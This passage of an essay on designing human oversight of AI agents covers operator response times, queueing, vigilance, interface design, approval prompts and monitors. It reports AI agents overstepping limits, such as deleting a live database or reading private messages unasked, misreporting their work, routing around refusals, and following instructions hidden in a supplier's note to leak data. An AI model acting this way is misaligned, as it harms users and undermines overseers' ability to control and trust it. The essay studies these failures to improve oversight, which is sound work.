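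Real operators are probably slower than this. The crews knew that a fault could come at any minute. They had four or five members, whereas a plant usually has two or three per reactor, and timing stopped when any member acted. Beare and colleagues therefore warn against using the figures for individuals. A person overseeing an AI agent alone, after three uneventful hours, has none of these advantages.

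A designer should therefore decide how many late interventions are tolerable, then measure the matching percentile of response times. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, instead suggests comparing the median review time with the time available. A system could pass that test with nearly half of its reviews finishing too late. Measuring the slowest responses takes many trials, and 24 crews are too few to show what happens one time in a hundred. The measurements also go out of date, and the current US nuclear standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers tracking response times as well as calculating and validating them.

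An operator with enough time can still choose the wrong action, but as Beare and colleagues put it, "the absence of sufficient time insures failure".

### When the operator is busy

This assumes the operator is free when the request arrives. If a few people oversee many agents or vehicles, a request may have to wait, and that wait must also fit within the time left before harm cannot be undone.

The Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, estimates this wait. It assumes that requests arrive independently at random and that the time needed to handle them varies randomly around an average. Suppose three operators receive 12 requests an hour, each of which takes ten minutes on average. That is two hours of work arriving every hour, so the load *a* is 2, and each operator is busy two-thirds of the time. With three operators, the chance that a request has to wait is

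*P = B / (1 + a + a²/2 + B), where B = (a³/6) × 3/(3 − a)*

Here *B* is 4 and *P* is 4/9, or about 44%. The team can complete 18 requests an hour and receives 12, so the mean wait over all requests, including those answered at once, is *P*/(18 − 12) hours, or about 4.4 minutes. Requests that have to wait take ten minutes on average to reach an operator.

Small changes in staffing or demand have large effects:

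| Operators | Requests per hour | Share that must wait | Mean wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 17% | 0.9 minutes |
| 3 | 12 | 44% | 4.4 minutes |
| 3 | 15 | 70% | 14 minutes |
| 3 | 17 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 2 | 12 | Nearly all, eventually | Grows without limit |

The last row shows the result of removing one of the three people, which a manager might be tempted to do after seeing them idle for a third of their shift.

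In *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents, Besanson (2026) applies the same formula to requests that agents pass to people. If the mean wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action, he calls the arrangement structurally too slow. The organisation must then add staff, send fewer requests to people or block the action outright. In his worked example, the software holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes and refuses it if nobody has decided by then.

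Besanson is right to treat staffing as part of the design, but his comparison is too generous because it uses the average wait and leaves out the time an operator needs to decide. With three operators and 12 requests an hour, the mean wait is 4.4 minutes, but about 53% of requests take longer than ten minutes from arrival to decision. Under a ten-minute limit, a large share of requests would be refused, though somewhat fewer than 53% because each refusal shortens the queue.

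The formula is optimistic when one event triggers many requests at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, driverless cars met thousands of dark traffic lights, and some stopped to ask remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the spike in requests created a backlog and added to congestion. In a regulatory filing, Waymo said that its cars wait until the staff answer. Waiting for approval became a source of harm. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

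Operators can shorten a queue by checking each request less carefully. The queueing model in *Queue & AI* (2026) gives one reason to do so, which is that scrutinising an item delays more of the others when the queue is longer. But a team could meet its time limit this way while no longer overseeing anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead recommends limiting each reviewer's load. When requests exceed that limit, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or brings in more reviewers.

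### Choosing between approval, interruption and reversal

The timing condition gives a rule for choosing among the three kinds of intervention. It applies separately to each type of action, because the same agent may edit a draft in one step and delete a database in the next.

If someone can fully undo an action, and will notice the problem in time to do so, the application can act first and a person can check later. If nobody can fully undo it but the harm builds up gradually, the ability to interrupt it is enough, provided that even a slow response, including any wait for a free operator, fits within the time budget. If the harm would be complete before a slow response arrived, a person should approve the action beforehand. Prior approval works only if delaying the action does little harm and there are enough people to review the requests properly.

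When a recruitment agent emails rejections overnight, an email cannot be recalled once it is sent. An operator who notices a fault at midnight can still protect applicants who have not been emailed, but not those who have. If the operator approves the whole list before the first email goes out, every applicant is protected, and waiting until morning does little harm.

When a person can neither react in time nor safely hold the action, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* leaves two options: letting the software act within limits that an accountable person has set in advance, or not automating the action. Its example is software that immediately blocks a suspicious source of internet traffic, with a block that expires automatically. The framework treats reversibility as the most important criterion, which fits the PocketOS case. However, nobody has yet tested whether organisations that follow the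 framework suffer less harm.

The hospital's head-scan software needs more than one of these arrangements. If a radiologist had to approve every change to the queue, a patient with a brain haemorrhage might have to wait for approval. The software should therefore be allowed to move a suspicious scan up immediately, since the radiologist will soon look at it and a false alarm delays the other patients by a few minutes. Moving a scan down is riskier because staff might not notice a mistake until the patient gets worse. The hospital should require approval for this or prohibit it.

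## What must the interface show for an operator to notice and understand a fault?

The operator of the overfilling oil tank took one minute to notice the alarm and four more to work out which valve to close. A good display can shorten both times, but only if the operator looks at it, believes it and understands it. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied why people fail to do these things, and recent experiments with AI have found many of the same failures.

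### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens when engineers automate an industrial process and leave a person to monitor it. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they still give people the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator must check a computer that the company installed because it makes decisions faster and more accurately than a person. The operator therefore can't verify those decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

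Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep watch on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. The figure comes from Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare moments when it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but not by urging people to be especially attentive. The failure of urging is another reason to doubt that the AI Act's requirement to keep operators aware of automation bias will achieve much by itself.

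Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets the longer they watch. People may get worse at telling a target from the background, demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or look away or daydream. Klein and Feltmate find good evidence that the second often happens. One explanation is that people gradually match how often they report a target to how often targets occur. If so, brighter highlighting won't fully solve the problem, because faults will still be rare.

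The decline is not universal. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 specialists in England read the mammograms of more than a million women. The share of cancers they detected didn't fall over 200 consecutive cases, which for most readers meant over two hours without a 20-minute break. They also raised fewer false alarms, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. But these specialists set their own pace and had to decide on every woman's images. Someone who watches an AI agent in case it errs may have nothing to decide for an hour. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies of automated driving in which people got worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. It therefore seems better to give operators a series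 of real decisions at their own pace than to ask them to watch a screen.

Skills also fade without use. Bainbridge pointed out that a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced after years of monitoring, and that when they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly recommends that people who oversee AI agents regularly do the underlying task without AI.

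Even an alert, skilled operator may have lost track of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. They lack situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. At PocketOS, showing an operator the raw delete command would have supplied only the first level. The operator would also have needed to understand that the volume held the live database and foresee that staff would lose their bookings.

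Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less likely to know critical information and to be able to take over as automation becomes more extensive and reliable. A presentation from the National Academies cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that supports part of this, in which people had less situation awareness at higher degrees of automation while the automation was working well.

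An AI application can get much worse before its users notice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0%. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in the AI's performance unprompted, and 18 reported one when the researchers asked directly.

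Half the participants had to judge each recording before seeing the AI's answer, which should have kept them thinking for themselves. Their first judgements stayed about equally accurate throughout, but they changed enough of them after seeing the AI's answers that their final judgements were less accurate. In the last block they scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. All the participants had read beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that this figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI, although the experiment can't confirm it.

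### What people miss in an agent's work

An AI agent usually leaves a trace, a record of its plan, actions and reasons, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can find errors in these traces. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

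In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, approve actions or take over the browser. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and collecting tuna recipes went wrong in five of ten. Working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of those attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it estimated the price and carried on. Three participants noticed this, but none reached the right answer. In the pizza attempt that went wrong, the trace recorded three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

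The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. The specification also took the longest to review. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants' written reasons also suggest that the type of summary mattered, because many accepted a wrong answer when the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it read the wrong line there.

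For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Ticks, question marks and crosses showed whether the answer met each requirement, and participants could click to see the supporting evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary trace | New interface |
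|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Mean time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The study was too small to settle whether the new interface saved time, since the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The interval for the rise in false confidence only just excludes zero. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, which the summary percentages don't show. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the ordinary trace.

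The ticks may explain the extra confidence, because a display like this presents the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form. The researchers added the ticks by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied whether people know when their own checking has lapsed. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some deliberately checked less when little was at stake, but others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One noticed the lapse after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

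The researchers then had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the tests did not catch. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures.

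Participants fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 silent-fault tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but produced evidence that could expose the fault in only 35, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

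Time on task reliably distinguished success from failure, but gaze, heart and breathing measures did not. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 on those where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent more of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured oversight by clicks and keystrokes could therefore wrongly judge the busiest operators to be the most careful.

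A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their results. Practice may account for some of that, though the improvement fits Mackworth's finding about feedback. Four of the agent's six programs in this experiment contained a fault, and people working with a better agent would have fewer reminders to be careful.

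### When most alarms are false

If people can't watch for rare faults, software can alert them. Bainbridge recommended this for any unlikely event that an operator must notice quickly, but warned that "a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help".

Suppose one in every 1,000 actions by an agent is faulty, and a detector flags 90% of the faulty actions but also 5% of the sound ones. In 100,000 actions there are 100 faults, of which it flags 90. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 sound actions. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are real, or about 1 in 57. In general,

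*share of alarms that are real = f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × a)*

where *f* is the share of actions that are faulty, *d* the share of faults the detector catches and *a* the share of sound actions it flags. If the agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and each alarm takes two minutes to check, the operator has about 100 minutes of checking to do every hour.

An operator who has just dismissed 50 false alarms has a good reason to dismiss the next one unread. A clinician in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* didn't want AI triage at all if it "clutters my 'hot list' with junk". A better detector helps only if it improves in the right way:

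| Change to the example | Alarms that are real | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 57 | 90% |
| The detector catches every fault | 1 in 51 | 100% |
| It flags 0.5% of sound actions instead of 5% | 1 in 7 | 90% |
| A second, equally good and independent detector must agree | 1 in 4 | 81% |
| It checks only a risky type of action, 1 in 50 of which is faulty | 1 in 4 | 90% of the faults of that type |

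Adding a second detector works this well only if the two make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both are language models with similar training. Checking only a risky type of action needs no better technology, and it resembles how engineers handle alarms in process plants. For each proposed alarm, they ask what the operator should do and what would happen if nobody did it. If the operator has nothing to do, the engineers have the signal logged instead of raising an alarm. They rank the remaining alarms by how severe the consequences are and how much time the operator has to respond. They also filter out brief fluctuations and suppress alarms caused by a fault already on the screen.

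An AI agent's interface should simply log an edit that anyone can easily undo, but raise an alarm when the agent deletes a storage volume. If one expired password causes 40 failed steps, the operator should get one alarm about the password.

Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system stops working. A screen showing no alarms looks the same whether the agent is doing well or the detector crashed an hour ago, so the display should show when the detector last completed a check.

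### When an explanation helps

Explanations meant to help an operator judge an AI application's output can increase overreliance, which means accepting wrong outputs. In a 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Some participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treated the mere presence of evidence as a reason to accept a wrong answer. A model's explanation also may not reflect how it reached its output.

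Vasconcelos and colleagues replied in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easier than working out the answer, and people will ignore one that takes as much effort as the task. In the billing program, a paragraph about how the code handles refunds would leave the programmer with as much to verify as before. A line showing a charge of 100, a refund of 100 and a balance of 100 would let them spot the error in seconds.

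I think this reply is largely right, but it sets a demanding standard. The ticks in the new trace interface were quick to read, but verifying them still meant going through the evidence, so it was easier to believe them.

### What the display should contain

The operator needs to know what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and then has to choose an intervention before time runs out. Six items follow from this, and the experimental support for them is uneven:

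| Item | What it tells the operator | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Current action and its actual result | What is happening | Partial: people use traces and screenshots but miss errors in them |
| Goal, requirements and assumptions | Whether the action fits the task | Mixed: best of three summaries, but no clear gain in accuracy in the controlled study |
| Uncertainty | Which outputs to check first | Schlicker and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues suggest it but did not test it |
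| Limits of competence | When to distrust the application in general | Indirect: doctors who had read a high accuracy figure rarely noticed the decline |
| Time left | Whether to investigate or stop at once | None in these studies; it follows from the time budget |
| Available interventions | What the operator can do, and what each option would lead to | Users ask for more options, but these studies did not test whether that prevents harm |

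The interface should show the result of an action as reported by the system the agent acted on. In the pizza order, the shop's cart page was accurate even though the agent's trace was wrong. Showing the cart next to the trace would have made the mismatch easy to see.

A statement of what the agent doesn't know is probably more useful than a single percentage. Participants valued seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find. From a note such as "Child's price not found, estimated from the adult price", the operator knows what to look up. The interface needs to be similarly specific about the limits of the system's competence. The 96% in the heart-sound experiment came from past tests and gave the doctors no information about the recordings they were hearing. A hospital could instead display how often recent outputs agreed with confirmed diagnoses, though such figures arrive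 late and would miss a sudden failure.

Showing all six items in full would overwhelm the operator. Participants wanted a short overview from which they could open the details. Most also wanted to do other work while the agent ran, so the display should also show what has changed since the operator last looked. This would partly replace the half hour that Bainbridge's operators spent learning what the plant was doing.

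Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The aquarium agent instead guessed a missing price and carried on. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily identified faulty code when the tests failed visibly, so an agent that can't meet a requirement should report the failure prominently instead of working around it.

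At PocketOS, an approval prompt built this way would have shown that the agent was about to delete the volume holding the live database, that its task concerned only the test copy, and that the deletion would take effect immediately.

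## Do approval prompts stop an AI agent's harmful actions?

A clear prompt could have saved the PocketOS database, but only if someone had read it before clicking. In three experiments from 2026, people refused between 14% and 76% of the harmful or unrequested actions they were asked to approve. The rate depended partly on what the prompts displayed and probably also on how rarely a request was harmful.

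### From tool call to execution

A language model on its own can only produce text. To delete a storage volume, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the volume's identifier. A separate program checks the call against its rules and then runs it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. If the program holds the call, it shows an approval prompt that describes the call and has buttons to allow or refuse it. If the person allows the call, the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal and often tries another way.

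In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reads and searches files without asking, but waits for approval before running commands or changing files.

The program itself has to hold an action until a person approves it, because the model may not follow an instruction such as "confirm before acting." *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that had received that instruction and still deleted messages from a safety researcher's inbox.

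An agent may also act without approval when its settings require it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval", and the browser's console showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to approve every action themselves. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings at all.

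The program must also execute the same action that the person approved. If the arguments can change after approval, or if the agent wrote the description, the person may have agreed to something else. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes tying each approval to the action's actual effect rather than the agent's description of it. Its test cases include a look-alike email domain and an account number with transposed digits. A hurried reader could easily miss either error even in an exact display, so software should compare such details with the user's original request and highlight any difference.

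### Why people accept almost every request

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer figure of 97%, from August 2026. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person would also accept 97 of them.

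Users turn off approval prompts more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval, in which the agent runs without asking, in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn is about 45 seconds.

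Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Interruptions per action may not rise if experienced users' turns contain more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found about five actions per instruction when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when they seemed to be an expert. Expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with the product, but if the same numbers applied to experienced users, interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75.

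Most interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections, and the next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks that need more input.

People's responses to plans are better evidence for a change of strategy. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People also make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session, but only 20% of those about how to do it. They evidently pay attention when the question concerns their goals. But harm can come from a step that no plan mentions. For example, a plan to fix a login problem in PocketOS's test copy would have looked fine, but the agent chose to delete the volume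 while carrying out the work.

To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

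That decline is what approval fatigue would produce, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve after too many requests. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved the command, because about five in six did so even early in a session. Most of them apparently weren't reading critically from the start. They were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic published the result to justify making automatic review the default in its product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an outside comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions but wants independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting malicious instructions.

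People describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* says the underlying conflict is that the person overseeing the agent is also trying to get their own work done with it.

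Users probably both tire of approval prompts and sensibly switch from approving actions to watching them, and which of these matters depends on the action. Watching makes sense for edits that version control can undo, but it can't prevent a deletion that takes effect at once. The remaining safeguard may be software that approves actions in the user's place. Claude Code now uses such software by default and OpenAI's Codex offers it, as *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes.

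### When every step is allowed but the result is not

Even a careful reader can approve a harmful action if the prompt shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile a company's supplier invoices and tells it that the outside auditor may receive "summary totals only". An attacker has hidden instructions in one supplier's note, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

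The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Reading invoices and writing a file were also part of the job. Each step looks acceptable on its own, but together they send the auditor the data that the user wanted to hold back. The prompt doesn't show this, because the problem lies in how the agent made the file.

To detect it, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which sources each file comes from. If *L* is the set of everything a file descends from, then whenever the agent writes a new file,

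*L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ …*

The new file inherits the full ancestry of every input, so the ancestry of report.csv includes the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent calls the file. A correct file of totals would also descend from those rows, so the monitor has to track how the agent made the file, and it records copying and deriving as different kinds of link. The monitor bases these records only on the calls the agent actually made, never on the agent's account of them.

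The monitor's record feeds an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. The screen shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact transfer and, above the buttons, the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It doesn't state that the transfer breaks the restriction, so the person has to judge that.

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three simpler screens. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of the four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

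| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Harmful approvals fell from 55.0% to 32.5%, and nearly three-quarters of that fall came from giving people more facts. The ledger's advantage over a log with the same facts is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The ledger did no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain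 a long chain.

Each decision takes about 17 seconds longer with the ledger than with the plain prompt, which adds up to nearly half an hour a day for someone who answers 100 prompts. People also refused more harmless requests with the ledger, 14% compared with 8%. At those rates, if only one of 1,000 requests were harmful, a person would wrongly refuse about 142 with the ledger and 83 with the plain prompt.

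Few people would keep refusing that many good requests, and most would probably start to approve more of everything, including the harmful requests. Participants with the plain prompt refused 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The comparison is rough because the commands were different. The participants also had nothing to do except review requests, half of which were harmful, while the testers were in the middle of a coding task and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Real work is more like the testers' situation, and nobody has yet tested the ledger under those conditions.

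### Rules written in advance

If people tire of prompts, they could instead decide once, before the agent starts, what it may do. Yan tested this on 113 people who didn't work in the software industry and who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions nobody had asked for, such as buying travel insurance and reading private messages.

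One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a language model allowed eight necessary actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The last group first wrote a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

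| Result | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than approval of every action did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference between the rules and the model's review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing participants later than the rest, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

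Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still led to a prompt. They approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

The rules added so little protection because "ask" was so popular. People with rules did worse than people without them because they approved overreach more often. If they had approved it as rarely as the people who judged every action, they would have blocked about 61% of it, practically the same as the 60% in the table. The reason they approved more is unclear from the experiment, but perhaps people who have set up rules assume that whatever still reaches them is probably acceptable.

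Some of these approvals may not be failures. One overreach action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and all 31 people in the rules group who got a prompt for it approved, perhaps because they wanted the call. That explanation is less plausible for reading private messages, which 74% approved in the rules group and 35% in the group that judged every action. No task needed private data, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only overreach, but just ten of 35 people chose it. Participants didn't know what actions would come up, though, and "ask" looks like the cautious choice.

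Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, including the one that protected them least. A company therefore can't judge its prompts by asking users whether they feel in control. Yan suggests the settings page show examples of what "ask" would send back to the user, with an estimate of how often that would happen.

### What a good prompt contains

For the invoice file, a good prompt would contain roughly this:

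| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| The user's own restriction | "Summary totals only" for the external auditor |
| The exact action | Email report.csv to the auditor's address |
| The combined effect | The file contains raw invoice rows, which the agent copied from the invoices |
| Evidence | Links to the file and to the steps that produced it |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall the email after it goes out |
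| Choices | Send it; don't send this file; don't send anyone raw invoice data |

The first four parts come from Hossain and colleagues, who tested them together, so it isn't clear how much each one contributes. The last two are based on the interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues and haven't been tested. Practitioners care whether an action can be undone, so the prompt could name the backup or command that would undo it.

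Approval prompts need more specific choices than "allow" and "deny" because agents look for another route after a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits those refusals were meant to set. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between forbidding an agent to read a password file and forbidding anything that requires the password. A user who means the second should be able to select it with one click, and the program should apply that refusal to later steps.

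Approval prompts must also be rare to work well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats human review as a limited resource that is depleted with use. The paper's fatigue curve comes from a simulation, but the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it. The most obvious way to reduce prompts is to stop asking about actions that someone can easily reverse. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API appear irreversible, so a product that held only those for approval would interrupt the user for one action in 125. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of nearly a million calls, and software would have to recognise irreversible actions before they ran.

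For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. In long tasks, it may help to ask the user to check the work at a few points along the way. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants preferred this to the usual practice of checking only the finished result, by which time an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it.

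Some products try to reduce prompts by learning from a user's past answers. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because people also approve out of habit or under deadline pressure. A system that learned from users who accept 97% of requests would soon stop asking them about almost all actions.

Anthropic advises lawmakers not to require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but its advice fits the evidence on fatigue. It still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. The two recommendations are consistent if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to do them properly.

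### What no prompt can fix

Approval prompts can't stop harmful actions that don't trigger them. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered everything run through Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice permits any command, because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

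Software also has to recognise which actions need a prompt. Yan's program used a language model to sort tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a simulation of a "never" rule for each type of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Sending the model's least confident answers to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

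A prompt about combined effects has a similar weakness, because it depends on a monitor to link the agent's steps. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when part of the event record was missing. If the monitor misses the link between report.csv and the raw rows, the prompt describes an ordinary attachment, and a careful person has no reason to refuse it.

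## How should pause, takeover and stop controls be built?

Approval prompts miss some harmful actions and people approve others, so an operator also needs controls that work while an agent is running. The most obvious is the stop button mentioned in Article 14 of the AI Act. But stopping an agent can lose work in progress and require a restart, and the operator often has to decide before knowing whether anything is wrong.

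### A third option between stopping and carrying on

Many trucks have a brake assistant meant to prevent serious rear-end collisions. If a car joins the motorway close in front of the truck, the assistant may brake when the driver doesn't want it to. Some drivers switch it off in such situations and occasionally forget to switch it on again. The truck then has no automatic protection against these collisions.

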